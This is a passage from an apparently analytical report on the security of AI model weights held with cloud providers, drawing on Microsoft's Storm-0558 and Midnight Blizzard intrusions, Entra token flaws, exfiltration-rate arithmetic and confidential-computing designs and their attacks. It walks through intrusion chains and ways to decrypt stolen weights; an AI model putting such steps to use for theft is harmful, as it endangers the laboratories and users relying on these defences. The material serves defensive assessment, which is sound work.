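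To get into an organization, an intruder would have needed its tenant ID, which is public, and an internal number for one of its users. Microsoft assigned these numbers in sequence, so he could have guessed one within minutes or hours. He could also have read them from guest accounts, which organizations create for one another's staff. Mollema estimated that by going from guest account to guest account, an intruder could have gathered the information needed to enter most of the world's tenants within minutes.

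The victims would have had little to go on:

| What the intruder does | What the victim's logs contain |
|---|---|
| Requests an actor token in his own tenant | Nothing |
| Reads the victim's users, groups, applications and security settings | Nothing |
| Creates an account or grants himself new permissions | Usually an audit entry that seems to come from a genuine administrator |

The third step could give an intruder access to weights, because an organization's top administrators can grant themselves rights over its Azure subscriptions, and so over any storage or machine it runs there. An intruder could also have created an administrator account and used it to sign in to other companies' applications that accept the organization's Entra logins. A laboratory that used Entra for staff logins but kept its weights with Amazon or Google might have been exposed too, depending on how it had connected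 Entra to that provider.

The audit entries did contain a clue, because they paired the administrator's user name with the display name of Exchange or another Microsoft service. Mollema published a search for this mismatch, but someone who did not know about it would have seen an ordinary change by an administrator.

Mollema reported the flaw on July 14, 2025, and Microsoft had deployed a fix worldwide by July 17. On August 6, Microsoft also blocked the method he had used to obtain the tokens. MITRE's *CVE-2025-55241*, the official public record of the flaw, gives it the maximum severity score of 10.

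Microsoft found no abuse in its internal records. Customers can't repeat that check, because reading their directories through the flaw left nothing in their logs. Mollema tested the individual steps only in his own tenants, so nobody has shown the full attack against a real organization, let alone an AI laboratory. He thought Microsoft's separate clouds for national governments probably couldn't be reached from the public cloud, because they use their own signing keys. This supports the Board's advice to limit how many customers any one key covers.

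### Copying a terabyte

An intruder who can read the weights still has to copy them out. Storm-0558 could take only the useful emails, and a single message might have been worth the effort, but someone who wants to run a stolen model needs nearly all of its weights.

The size of a set of weights is the number of parameters (the individual learned numbers) times the bytes that each one takes up. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each comes to 1 terabyte (TB), or $8 \times 10^{12}$ bits. If $S$ is the size in bytes and $r$ the speed of the connection in bits per second, copying takes

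$$t = \frac{8S}{r}.$$

| Speed | Time to copy 1 TB |
|---|---|
| 10 Mbit/s | 9.3 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 22 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 2.2 hours |
| 10 Gbit/s | 13 minutes |

At two bytes per parameter, these times double. A thief could shorten them by rounding the weights before copying, though this would reduce the model's quality somewhat. Data centers have connections far faster than these, so the size of the weights alone offers little protection.

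Because model weights are large, a laboratory can slow their theft by limiting how much data its machines may send out. This is practical because a model's answers are tiny compared with its weights. Suppose a server sends users 10,000 words a second at six bytes each, which is about 0.5 Mbit/s. A thief limited to that speed would need more than six months to copy 1 TB.

Whether a limit is strict enough depends on how long the thief has. Let $T$ be the time between the start of the copying and the moment someone cuts him off. He fails to get a complete copy if

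$$rT < 8S.$$

Storm-0558 had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, long enough for a thief to copy 1 TB at only 2.2 Mbit/s, which is slower than most home internet connections. After the State Department reported the intrusion, Microsoft's investigators needed another ten days to understand it. In that time, a thief could copy almost 11 TB at 100 Mbit/s.

A limit also does nothing about data that leaves by another route. The State Department could not have slowed Storm-0558 by restricting its own network, because the group downloaded the mail directly from Microsoft's servers. Similarly, a thief with a token that the storage service accepts might never touch the laboratory's machines.

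The laboratory can set rules that release its files only to certain machines and restrict what those machines send out, but the provider's software stores and enforces those rules. An intruder with administrator rights can change them, though this should leave a log entry. An intruder who gets beneath the control plane, into the provider's storage hardware or the software that runs customers' machines, can copy the data from a place where the laboratory's rules don't apply. The intruder could also move the data to another tenant over the data center's fast internal links and send it out slowly from there.

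The provider could impose limits, but they would have to accommodate all its customers' traffic. Large transfers are also normal inside the data center. A laboratory that serves many users regularly sends full sets of weights to new machines, so one more terabyte would not look suspicious by itself.

### How the State Department noticed

The State Department caught Storm-0558 with an alert that its analysts had written themselves and named "Big Yellow Taxi." The alert used a log called MailItemsAccessed, which records each time a person or application opens mail. According to the Board, the analysts, who had three years' experience with suspicious mailbox access, listed the applications that normally opened the department's mail and set rules to flag any departure from that pattern.

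This log was a good place to look because the group still had to open the mail, even though its forged tokens left no trace in the identity system's sign-in records. CISA later imitated the downloads as closely as it could without the stolen key, and concluded that the group could not have avoided creating entries in the log.

The activity that triggered the alerts could have been normal, and the same rule had raised false alarms before. The department rated the event as moderate but investigated it over a holiday weekend and confirmed the intrusion on June 19.

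It could do this only because it had bought Microsoft's G5 license for government agencies, which included the log as a premium feature. Few, if any, of the other victims had that license. After identifying a victim, Microsoft could switch on the extra logging, but it could not supply entries for earlier weeks because it had never collected them.

The Commerce Department learned this after Microsoft notified it on June 23. The department asked for the internal logs that Microsoft had used to trace the group, but received only part of what it needed for a full assessment. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre could not verify what Microsoft told it about earlier activity, because none of the British victims had the premium logs. Most victims depended on Microsoft to tell them they had been breached.

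A customer may also receive the provider's notice and not realize there was a breach. Congressman Don Bacon thought Microsoft's email asking him to change his password looked fraudulent. He changed it anyway, without using the link, and learned from the FBI about a month later that hackers had been in his email.

Better access to logs would not have solved everything. The Board heard that few organizations examined the MailItemsAccessed log in detail because it contains so much data, and that smaller organizations would find it hard to do so.

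Unauthorized access should be easier for an AI laboratory to detect with weights than with email. Many applications have good reasons to open mail, but very few programs should ever read a full set of weights, so an alert on any unexpected reader should rarely produce false alarms. The alert would have to use a log of reads from storage, since a log of sign-ins might not record the access. It would also miss a thief who posed as one of the expected programs, unless it took account of how much data the thief read and where they sent it.

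### What the Board asked providers to record and disclose

In Recommendation 10, the Board asked providers to work with CISA on a minimum standard for logs. A provider would log all access to a customer's business data, including access by the provider itself, keep the logs for at least six months, and let the customer read them at no extra charge. However, a provider that stole weights could also alter the logs, as Habryka feared.

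Six months of logs is enough to investigate an intrusion like the one in 2023, but it may be too little for a theft of model weights, because a thief who kept the copy secret might go undetected for years. A laboratory can keep its logs for longer by saving them somewhere the provider doesn't control.

Four more recommendations cover what providers should disclose:

- **Recommendation 14:** report every suspected state-linked attack on their infrastructure or corporate systems to the US government, even if no law requires it.
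- **Recommendation 15:** when an investigation begins, be open about what they don't know as well as what they do.
- **Recommendation 16:** promptly correct significant errors in statements to customers or the public.
- **Recommendation 17:** publish all vulnerabilities in CVE, the public catalog of security flaws, including those that customers don't need to do anything about.

Recommendation 14 would not necessarily help a laboratory, because the provider would report to the government. A laboratory that wants the same warning has to ask for it in its contract.

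The Board had seen why Recommendation 15 was needed, because in 2023 Microsoft put off contacting CISA until it could confirm more details of the intrusion. An early warning that weights may be at risk is valuable even if it turns out to be wrong, because a laboratory can take a server offline for a few days and then restore it, but it can't recall a copy that has already been stolen.

Recommendation 17 addressed providers' common practice of not publishing flaws they could fix on their own, which made it hard for customers to know how often such flaws occurred. Microsoft has since published at least two in Entra. It issued a CVE entry for the actor-token flaw in September 2025, seven weeks after the first fix. On August 20, 2026, it disclosed that an attacker could have run their own code on the identity service without logging in.

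A Microsoft engineer had found the second flaw, and the company had already fixed it. Help Net Security's *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)* (2026) quotes Microsoft as saying it published the entry for transparency. The headline is wrong about exploitation because Microsoft had at first mistakenly marked the flaw as exploited. Microsoft changed this to "No" the next day, according to @IT's *Entra IDにCVSS 10.0の脆弱性 認証不要でコード実行の恐れ、必要な対策は?* (2026), and its *CVE-2026-69836* now shows the correction.

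One day is much better than the six months Microsoft took to correct its crash-dump account, but customers still learned whether anyone had attacked the service from a single word in a database, and they could not see the evidence behind either version.

### The logs Microsoft lost in 2024

After the 2023 intrusion, Microsoft began giving more customers its security logs by default at no extra charge. It told The Record about the change that July, and in March 2024 the Board wrote that Microsoft had charged for detailed logs "until recently." Lower prices help only if the provider collects the logs, and in September 2024 Microsoft failed to collect some of them.

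The problem began late on September 2. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers’ cloud security logs*, Microsoft's fix for a fault in its log collection service triggered another in the internal software that uploads log data. Microsoft's notice to customers, which Business Insider obtained, gives September 19 as the end date, while SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability* gives early October.

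The affected products included Entra and Sentinel, a service customers use to look for attacks. SC Media also lists Azure Monitor and several others. Cybersecurity Dive describes the loss as partial and quotes Microsoft vice president John Sheehan as saying the company had reversed the change and informed every affected customer.

Microsoft said that the logging failure between September 2 and 19 had nothing to do with a security compromise, but that doesn't rule out an intruder being active while logs were missing. During that period, a thief copying at 100 Mbit/s could have taken a 1 TB model in less than a day. Even a customer that had paid for every log Microsoft offered would have had an incomplete record of that day.

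A laboratory can reduce this risk by setting an alert for when expected log entries stop arriving. It can also have its own machines record when they load weights and where they send them. Someone should investigate any read that appears in the provider's log but not in the laboratory's records, or the reverse.

### What evidence would settle the question

Microsoft could find out which services would have accepted tokens signed with the stolen 2016 key without using the key itself. It could rebuild its services as they were in May 2023, sign test tokens with another consumer key, and publish a list of the services that accepted them. If Azure's control plane and storage service both rejected the tokens, Storm-0558 could not have used the stolen key to access customers' files directly. If either accepted them, Storm-0558 may have been one step from any weights stored in Azure, and the breach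 may have been limited to email only because of the targets the group chose.

To find out whether the group took that step, Microsoft would need Azure logs that identify the key behind each token, going back to when the group first had the key. Investigators could search any such logs for the consumer key's signature, as they did for email. But Microsoft suspects that the group stole the key in 2021, and it kept the logs it used to date the email intrusion for only 30 days, so complete Azure logs may no longer exist.

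A realistic test would be more useful to laboratories than a fuller account of the 2023 breach. A laboratory and its provider could place a dummy file the size of a real model in a separate tenant and give testers a forged administrator token. The laboratory and provider would then measure how quickly the testers could move the file ($r$ in the formula above) and how long it took someone to stop them ($T$).

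The testers should then try again with the same access as the provider's staff, without warning the people who monitor the logs. If only the provider's alarms go off, the laboratory would have to rely on the provider to report a theft by its own employees.

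## Whether Microsoft's security has changed since the report

The Board described Microsoft as it was in 2023 and early 2024. A laboratory choosing where to keep its weights needs to know how much of that description still holds. Microsoft has published four detailed progress reports on its repairs, but the measurements in them are its own. Intrusions and newly found flaws provide other evidence, which Microsoft did not select, but there are few of them and most can be interpreted in more than one way.

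The repairs are part of the Secure Future Initiative (SFI), which Microsoft announced in November 2023, four months before the Board finished its work. SecurityWeek's *After Major Cloud Hacks, Microsoft Unveils ‘Secure Future Initiative’* presented it as a response to a series of embarrassing hacks and compared it with Trustworthy Computing, the campaign Bill Gates launched by email in 2002. Microsoft promised to fix cloud flaws faster, manage signing keys better and ship products with safer default settings. The Board knew about the program and wanted Microsoft's chief executive and directors to oversee it directly.

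### The failures and the repairs

Most of the Board's technical criticisms now have a matching claim from Microsoft:

| What the Board found | What Microsoft reports | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rotated consumer keys by hand, then stopped | Both identity systems rotate their keys automatically (September 2024) | Watch the public lists of keys for changes |
| Microsoft protected the consumer keys poorly | HSMs hold the keys of both systems (September 2024). The consumer signing service runs on confidential virtual machines (April 2025), as do about 95% of the enterprise signing machines (November 2025) | Inspect the signing systems, with Microsoft's permission |
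| Services used many different libraries to check tokens | Standard libraries check more than 94% of enterprise tokens inside Microsoft (November 2025) | Have Microsoft sign test tokens with the wrong kind of key and present them to each service |
| The mail service accepted tokens that Microsoft had not issued | Checks against a record have "high coverage for critical tokens" (November 2025) | Have Microsoft sign test tokens without recording them |
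| One key could open any customer's mail | Many types of key now cover a narrower area (November 2025) | Ask which customers each key covers |
| Microsoft had no logs of the theft | It keeps identity system logs for two years (September 2024) | Inspect the logs, with Microsoft's permission |

Microsoft's announcements don't name an outside assessor who confirmed any of these claims. That doesn't make them doubtful, since misreporting them would be a large legal and commercial risk for Microsoft. But Microsoft chose what to measure, and several of the figures are less reassuring than they look.

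Automatic key rotation is the repair that most directly addresses the Board's criticism, and the easiest to check. Microsoft said, in a statement quoted by TechTarget, that its HSM service now generates, stores and rotates the keys for both identity systems in its public and US government clouds. Repeating Wiz's comparison of Microsoft's public key lists every week for a year would show how long each key stayed listed, but not where Microsoft kept the matching private key.

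How well Microsoft now stores its keys is harder to judge. The Board accepted that ordinary HSMs may be impractical for a very large service, and in that case wanted isolated storage that releases keys as rarely as possible. In April 2025, Microsoft described a combination of HSMs and isolation features in Windows, and said it had added further protections after its own testers attacked the system. It had also moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines, which keep their memory encrypted. That move helps most if the signing machines hold keys in their own memory for a time, and less if an HSM makes every signature internally, because the machines then have less secret data in memory. A laboratory should ask Microsoft which design it uses.

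By November 2025, Microsoft had moved about 95 percent of the enterprise signing machines as well. If the remaining 5 percent use the same keys, those keys are only as safe as the older machines.

### Coverage by traffic

The share of enterprise tokens checked by Microsoft's standard libraries rose from 73 percent in September 2024 to 90 percent in April 2025 and 94 percent in November 2025. When most services use the same code, Microsoft can fix a mistake in one place. In 2023 the libraries did not check the type of key, so their wider use improves security only because Microsoft has since fixed them.

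The percentage counts tokens, so busy services dominate it. Let $w_i$ be the share of all tokens that service $i$ receives, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the service uses a standard library and 0 if it doesn't. The reported coverage is then

$$C = \sum_i w_i c_i.$$

An old interface that receives one token in 100,000 changes $C$ by a thousandth of a percentage point. But an intruder with a forged token needs only one service that will accept it, and one that few engineers still think about would be a good target. Mollema found his actor-token flaw in such an interface three months after Microsoft reported 90 percent. Whatever code that interface used, customers could not have learned about it from a figure weighted by traffic. They would learn more from a list of the services that still use their own code.

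Joy Chik, Microsoft's president of identity and network access, told TechTarget that putting both identity systems on the same token system lets the company strengthen them together. She said Microsoft had not done this earlier because it had prioritized the commercial cloud. Her explanation supports the Board's account of a neglected consumer system. But a mistake in the shared design can now affect both kinds of customer. The flaw behind the 2023 intrusion began when Microsoft combined two lists of keys that had been safer when kept separate.

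### Two years of logs

Microsoft's rule is to keep identity logs for two years. The Board's standard is to keep them until two years after a key expires, which is nearly the same if keys last only a few weeks.

Whether the two-year rule would have helped in the 2023 case depends on when the theft happened. When the investigation opened in mid-June 2023, the logs would have gone back to mid-June 2021. Storm-0558 was in the corporate network from April to August 2021, so the logs would have covered a theft in July but not one in May. The Board suggested keeping some logs for ten years or more, and logs of access to signing keys seem an obvious candidate.

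Logging elsewhere in the company was less complete. In November 2025, just over 72 percent of Microsoft's services met its standard format for security logs, and six of seven major log categories met the minimum retention period. Microsoft aims to keep security logs for two years and to make six months of appropriate logs available, the same period the Board wanted for customers. A laboratory that stores weights in Azure would need to know whether the storage service and the control plane are among the services that meet the standard log format.

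Microsoft has also added automatic alarms across its production systems, reporting more than 250 in November 2025 and more than 350 in July 2026. The Board found that in 2023 Microsoft had no alarm for tokens that did not look like its own, and these totals don't show whether it has since added one.

### Progress against the plan

SFI has 28 objectives, and Microsoft gives each a status. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) and Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) make it possible to follow the totals from the April 2025 figures:

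| Status | April 2025 | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target reached | None reported | None reported | 3 |
| Nearing completion | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Significant progress | 11 | 12 | 12 |
| The rest | 12 | 11 | 10, if there are still 28 |

Over fifteen months, the number of objectives in the top three rows rose from 16 to 18. This could mean that the work is slow, or that Microsoft raised its targets along the way. Microsoft warns that objectives may shift as threats change. Its summary of the July report counts the three finished objectives without naming them, so a customer can't tell from the total alone whether protecting signing keys is one of them.

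Microsoft fixed 73 percent of serious cloud vulnerabilities within its shortened deadline according to the April 2025 report, and 72 percent according to the November one. Microsoft says the rate stayed flat because it widened the program between the two reports. This figure is more useful than a rising count of training sessions because it also shows how often Microsoft misses its own deadline.

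The Board's first recommendation was a public plan with specific timelines. Microsoft publishes the status of each objective, but in the announcements from April 2025 to July 2026 only one piece of work has a target date. By 2029, Microsoft aims to move its critical products to encryption that a quantum computer could not break. Outsiders can see progress on the other work, but without target dates they can't tell whether it is late.

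### Governance and culture

The Board criticized Microsoft most harshly for how it made decisions, such as its decision to stop rotating consumer keys after the 2021 outage. Microsoft has since reorganized so that someone should be responsible for a risk like that.

Microsoft introduced a new governance structure in May 2024. By that September it had a Cybersecurity Governance Council of deputy chief information security officers, each responsible for part of the business. By April 2025 there were 14 deputies, and all had drawn up a ranked inventory of risks. Microsoft added three more functions in November 2025, including one for suppliers and other outside companies. The July 2026 announcement also mentions a central register of risks.

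If this structure had existed in 2021, the register should have listed the consumer keys that were no longer being rotated, with an officer's name beside the entry. That would have been a real improvement, but the officer might still have failed to persuade managers who feared another outage. An organization chart doesn't show whether an officer has that much influence.

Microsoft also ties security to individual employees' performance reviews, and more than 99 percent of full-time staff have completed a mandatory course. It says SFI has taken the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full time for 11 months, a figure it later updated to 35,000. These numbers measure effort, but Microsoft doesn't say in its announcements how often an employee was denied a bonus or promotion because of a poor security record. It also doesn't say how often a team postponed a product to fix a weakness, which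 the Board asked Microsoft to consider in its second recommendation.

In its only published measure of attitudes, Microsoft reported that "engineering sentiment around security" improved by nine points between February 2024 and November 2025, but it gave neither the scale nor the starting level. Engineers who know that security now affects their performance reviews also have a reason to answer such questions favorably.

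Microsoft's decisions to make its engineers' work less convenient are better evidence than survey results. By September 2024 it had cut the life of its engineers' personal access tokens to seven days and turned off SSH, a common method of remote login, for its internal code repositories. Chik said the company had not shortened the tokens' life earlier because it is often hard to balance security against productivity. With these changes Microsoft gave up some productivity for security, the choice the Board accused it of avoiding, though the sacrifice was small compared with the risk of a worldwide outage.

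### Midnight Blizzard

While the Board was still working, Microsoft disclosed another serious intrusion, by a group it calls Midnight Blizzard. The US government has attributed the group to Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service, the SVR. TechTarget's *Microsoft* dates the group's first access to November 2023, the month Microsoft announced its Secure Future Initiative (SFI).

The group did not need a stolen signing key. According to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard* (2024) and iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft*, it got from a forgotten test account to executives' email in four steps:

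1. It guessed the password of an account in an old tenant that Microsoft had used for testing. The method, called password spraying, is to try a few likely passwords on many accounts. The tenant did not require multifactor authentication, so the password was enough. The group sent its guesses through home internet connections to make them harder to spot.
2. It found an old test application that still had elevated access to Microsoft's corporate environment, and took it over. The application used OAuth, a standard that lets a program act in a system with its own permissions instead of a user's password.
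3. It created more OAuth applications, and a new user account that could approve them in Microsoft's corporate systems.
4. It used the old test application to give the new ones a role that opens mailboxes in Exchange Online.

This method also made the group harder to remove. Microsoft explained that an intruder who controls such applications can keep access after losing the original account.

Microsoft noticed the intrusion on January 12, 2024, six to ten weeks after it began, and disclosed it a week later. The group had read a very small percentage of the company's email accounts. ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* reports that these included the accounts of senior leaders and of security and legal staff.

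On March 8, Microsoft said that in recent weeks the group had used information from the stolen email to break into other systems, or try to. It had gained access to some of the company's source code repositories and internal systems. It was also trying to use secrets of various kinds contained in the emails. Customers had sent Microsoft some of these secrets, so the company searched the stolen email for them and warned the customers it identified. In February, the group increased parts of its attack, including password spraying, as much as tenfold.

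Storm-0558's intrusion raised the possibility that attackers could use access to a mailbox to reach more valuable systems. Midnight Blizzard later did this at Microsoft itself.

### What the Russian intrusion says about the reforms

The Board cited the case as a sign that Microsoft had not yet put the necessary governance in place. The start of the intrusion is only weak evidence against SFI, because no program could have cleaned up a company of Microsoft's size in its first month. It does support the Board's wider claim that the 2023 failures were not a single accident. In both cases Microsoft had left something old working, and an intruder found it before the company did.

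The two months after January 12 are more troubling. Microsoft had started its response and knew which mailboxes were affected, yet it still had to report new break-ins that used secrets from those mailboxes. Replacing every password and key that thousands of emails might contain takes time, but a company that expects a spy agency to read its email should keep fewer passwords and keys there.

In Microsoft's defense, the same group also broke into Hewlett Packard Enterprise's cloud email in December 2023, according to iTnews. Well-funded spies get into many large companies, so an intrusion alone is weak evidence about a company's culture. The lack of multifactor authentication is harder to excuse. Microsoft recommends this basic precaution to its own customers, and with it a guessed password would not have been enough to get in.

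The intrusion took place on Microsoft's corporate side, which is the most important limit for a laboratory. As of March 2024, the company had found no evidence that the group had compromised the systems Microsoft hosts for customers. Nothing public suggests that the group could reach customers' stored files, let alone model weights. But stolen source code can help a group look for flaws in those systems later, and customers who had emailed secrets to Microsoft were exposed however well they had configured their own tenants. A laboratory should therefore never send its provider a working credential in a support request, and should replace any it has already sent.

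Several of the later reforms fit this case closely:

- **Logins:** strong multifactor authentication covered 92 percent of employees' accounts in April 2025, and 99.97 percent of combinations of user and device in July 2026.
- **Old tenants:** Microsoft had removed 6.3 million by April 2025, and in November it reported removing another 560,000. It now does its testing in a separate group of tenants with strict access controls.
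- **Powerful applications:** a program to cut applications' excessive permissions was 78 percent complete in November 2025.
- **Secrets that cross boundaries:** Microsoft says it has isolated 98.7 percent of the credentials that could let an intruder move from one environment to another, up from about 94 percent in April 2025.

These large improvements make a repeat less likely. But 0.03 percent of 100,000 combinations is 30, and Midnight Blizzard needed only one account. The remaining combinations are also unlikely to be a random sample, because companies usually migrate their ordinary systems first and leave the strange old ones until last.

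Such percentages also cover only what is in Microsoft's inventory, so a forgotten test tenant isn't counted as either protected or unprotected. Microsoft has removed millions of tenants, which suggests that many had built up unnoticed, and a customer can't tell how much is still missing from the inventory.

### What later flaws can show

Three later episodes concern hosted services directly: the security logs Microsoft lost in September 2024, the actor-token flaw of July 2025 and the Entra flaw it disclosed in August 2026. Microsoft did not report that intruders had taken customers' data in any of them.

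Many other Microsoft flaws have little to do with hosting. The 2025 SharePoint attacks, for example, hit servers that customers ran themselves. Such attacks are evidence about how carefully Microsoft writes software and how quickly its customers install updates. They are much weaker evidence about how well Microsoft guards its own data centers, although it also writes the code that runs there.

According to Microsoft's figures, cloud flaws that required no action from customers made up roughly 5 percent of the CVE entries it published between January and November 2025 (53 of 1,096). A laboratory that judged Microsoft as a host by the full list would mostly be counting flaws in products it might not use.

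Even the 53 are ambiguous. Suppose $F$ is the number of serious flaws in a provider's cloud, $d$ the share that somebody finds and $r$ the share of those that the provider publishes. The public then sees

$$P = F \cdot d \cdot r.$$

Microsoft began publishing critical cloud flaws of this kind in 2024, which raised $r$. It has also tried to raise $d$ by paying $17 million in rewards for vulnerability reports and holding live events where outside researchers attack its products. Researchers in one such program found 180 flaws in its cloud and AI services. One would therefore expect a company following the Board's advice to publish more flaws, whether its cloud was getting safer or less safe.

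Microsoft now also uses AI to search for flaws. In July 2026 it described a system of AI agents that examines a cloud service's code, login settings, network and running state together, to find weaknesses that are dangerous only in combination. The 2023 intrusion depended on such a combination, since it needed an old key, a merged list and a missing check. Microsoft says its engineers confirmed more than 90 percent of the system's findings, which means it raises few false alarms. The figure does not measure how many real flaws the system misses, which matters more to a customer.

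The details of the incidents can therefore be a better guide than their number. Two details matter most: whether the provider found the problem before an attacker or a customer did, and whether the problem repeated an earlier mistake. By these standards the record since 2023 is mixed. A customer discovered Storm-0558, while Microsoft discovered Midnight Blizzard itself, but late. An outside researcher found the actor-token flaw, and a Microsoft engineer found the one disclosed in 2026. Of the four, the actor-token flaw is the most worrying evidence about the reforms, because it resembled the flaw Storm-0558 had used two years earlier.

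### What independent evidence would look like

The Board proposed ways for the US government to do some of the checking. Besides CISA's annual review, it wanted changes to FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal agencies. It asked FedRAMP to re-examine old approvals periodically, prioritizing the most widely used services (Recommendation 21). It also asked for special reviews by security experts from across the government after especially serious events (Recommendation 23). The findings of these special reviews would influence whether a service kept its approval, which would give the provider a strong reason to cooperate.

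A reviewer with that kind of access should ask for the exceptions rather than the percentages: the services that still check tokens with their own code, the signing machines outside confidential computing, and the applications that still have excessive permissions. For each one, the reviewer could ask how long it had been an exception and who had approved that. Any tenants or applications found after Microsoft declared an inventory complete would be especially informative, because they would show how far the inventories can be trusted.

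Outside testers could provide a different kind of evidence. Microsoft could let them start with the access that Midnight Blizzard had, an ordinary account in a test tenant, and publish how far they got and when Microsoft's staff noticed them. Its own testers have already led it to strengthen the protection of signing keys, so it has some experience with such tests.

Culture is harder to test because it shows mainly when security conflicts with something else the company wants. The clearest test would come if key rotation again caused a major outage, as in 2021, and angered customers. If the public lists kept changing on schedule in the following months, anyone could see that Microsoft had kept rotating its keys this time.

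## Whether encryption and hardware isolation can replace trust in the provider

A customer who watches Microsoft's public key lists can learn something about how the company manages its keys, but not enough to judge the rest of its security. Confidential computing would make that judgment less important. If a provider's machines can run a model without letting the provider read the weights, the provider is less able to leak them through carelessness or steal them.

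Hardware isolation depends on an enclave (also called a trusted execution environment), which is a protected part of a machine. The hardware encrypts the enclave's memory and closes it off from everything else, including the operating system. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes this as a way to separate roles, so that the cloud provider runs the chip, the chip maker secures it, and the customer controls the data.

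*Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by Anthropic and the security company Pattern Labs (now Irregular), applies this idea to model weights. The companies assume that an attacker may control everything outside the enclave, including the network, the storage and the rest of the machine.

### From an encrypted file to a running model

The design has five steps, each of which blocks a different kind of theft:

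1. The laboratory encrypts the finished weights and puts only the encrypted file in the provider's storage. Someone who copies the file can't use it without the key.
2. The provider's machine starts an enclave that contains a small program for loading and running models. The hardware blocks debugging tools and keeps the enclave's memory closed to the provider's own software, so an administrator of the machine can't look inside.
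3. The hardware computes a fingerprint of the program and signs a statement containing it. This is attestation, and it exposes anyone who has swapped the program for one that leaks the weights.
4. A key service checks the statement. If the program is on its approved list, the service sends the key for the weights, locked so that only this enclave can open it. Someone who intercepts the reply learns nothing.
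5. The enclave decrypts the weights, runs the model and sends out only the answers.

Let $h$ be the program's fingerprint, $e$ a temporary public key that the enclave has just created, $\sigma$ the hardware's signature on both, and $pk_{hw}$ the public key for checking that signature. If $H$ is the list of approved fingerprints, the key service applies the rule

$$\text{release the key if } \mathrm{Verify}(pk_{hw}, (h, e), \sigma) \text{ is true and } h \in H.$$

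It then encrypts its reply with $e$, whose private half never leaves the enclave.

This rule closely resembles the token check that failed in 2023. The rule is safe only if the service makes both checks and nobody has stolen the hardware's signing key. Confidential computing therefore moves some of the risk from the provider's signing keys to the chip maker's.

The weights also have to get from the main processor to the AI chips that do most of the computation. Some AI chips have their own enclave and can receive the weights in encrypted form. For others, the design attaches the chip to the main processor's enclave and blocks other programs from using the chip. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that this second method isn't fully secure, because the weights travel to the chip unencrypted.

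### What a forged administrator token would still get

Suppose a group like Storm-0558 forged a token for the laboratory's top administrator and the provider's control plane accepted it. (Nobody has shown that the 2016 key could do this.) The group could download the encrypted weights. Whether it could also decrypt them would depend mainly on where the laboratory ran its key service:

| Location of the key service | Could the group get the key? |
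|---|---|
| The provider's standard key service, in the laboratory's account | Yes, by changing the rule that says who may decrypt |
| A machine the laboratory controls, outside that provider | No, unless the machine accepts the provider's logins |
| Inside the enclave | No, because there is no outside rule to change |

Pattern Labs and Anthropic illustrate the first case with a compromised administrator account at Amazon. The thief finds the encrypted weights in storage, identifies the key, and gives himself permission to use it "with a simple policy edit". Attestation doesn't stop him, because the attestation requirement was part of the policy he edited.

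They call this option the most convenient of the three, but the provider could bypass the policy too, because it runs the key service.

The alternatives are harder to build. A laboratory with its own key service has to protect the keys, secure a connection over the internet and check attestations correctly. RAND's two highest security levels require the third option, in which the enclave creates and keeps the key. But some enclaves have no permanent storage, so the laboratory might have to keep one running all the time to avoid losing the key.

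Even with a well-placed key service, a forged administrator token would be useful to an intruder in several ways:

- He could keep the encrypted file and wait for the key to leak or for someone to break the encryption.
- He could start a second copy of the genuine enclave. The key service would see approved software and might release the key. The intruder still couldn't copy the weights, but he might be able to send the model his own requests.
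- He could look for readable copies elsewhere. The design covers only inference, the running of a finished model, and leaves out training and backups. A laboratory that trains in the cloud has readable weights there before the first step begins, unless it trains inside an enclave as well.
- He could attack the system on which the laboratory builds the enclave's program. If he slipped in malicious code before the laboratory approved it, the key service would hand him the key.

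The laboratory can reduce all four risks. For especially dangerous models, Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest keeping the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. The laboratory could also put the build system and the approved list beyond the reach of the provider's logins. With those precautions, the design would be a strong defense against a break-in like the one in 2023, because a group that opened the storage with a forged token would get only an encrypted file it couldn't read.

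### The chips and software that remain

The laboratory now has to trust the chipmaker, which designs the memory encryption and vouches for the key behind each attestation. The chipmaker also writes the firmware, the low-level software built into the chip, which customers usually can't inspect in full.

This trust has been misplaced before. A timeline by the blog Unmitigated Risk records that in February 2025 Google found a weakness in how AMD checked signatures on processor updates, which could have let someone load a malicious update. AMD disclosed in *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* that an attacker with administrator rights on the host could undermine protected machines on some of its Zen 5 chips. AMD has released or scheduled fixes.

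Two attacks reported in 2026 also need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) reports a software attack that extracts the secret seed behind attestation keys on AMD's Milan server chips. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, the German research center CISPA and Google claim that the other attack, TDXRay, lets a malicious cloud host infer sensitive data from an Intel-protected machine by observing parts of the processor that the machine shares with other programs. Intel replies in *TDXRay* (2026) that programmers can avoid this by following its guidance when they write software to run inside the enclave. That may be right, but it makes the laboratory's programmers responsible for guarding against a weakness in the isolation they rely on.

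Attacks of this kind often recover a short secret, such as a key, which is much smaller than a full set of weights but can be enough to unlock them. Unmitigated Risk also lists HyperTheft, a 2024 attack that extracted model weights themselves from protected memory.

The laboratory must also trust the program inside the enclave, which handles the decrypted weights. A bug in the program, or in any library it includes, could leak them. If the provider builds the program, the laboratory can't be sure what is in it. One solution is for both companies to build it separately from the same source code and compare the results. The laboratory must remove old versions from the approved list $H$. Otherwise an intruder can start an old version with a known flaw, receive the key because that version is still approved, and use the flaw to extract the weights.

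Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) acknowledges that the key server ultimately decides whether to trust an environment. Anthropic said it was exploring having other parties check the code and run their own key servers. This would help if one operator were compromised, as long as the operators didn't all rely on the same provider for their logins.

### The physical attacks of 2025

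Three research projects published in 2025 showed that someone who can open a server can cheaply defeat the protection by placing a small device between a memory module and its socket on the motherboard. The researchers did not need to break the encryption, because current server chips encrypt the same data at the same address in the same way every time, which lets an observer recognize repetitions.

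| Attack | Researchers | Equipment | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
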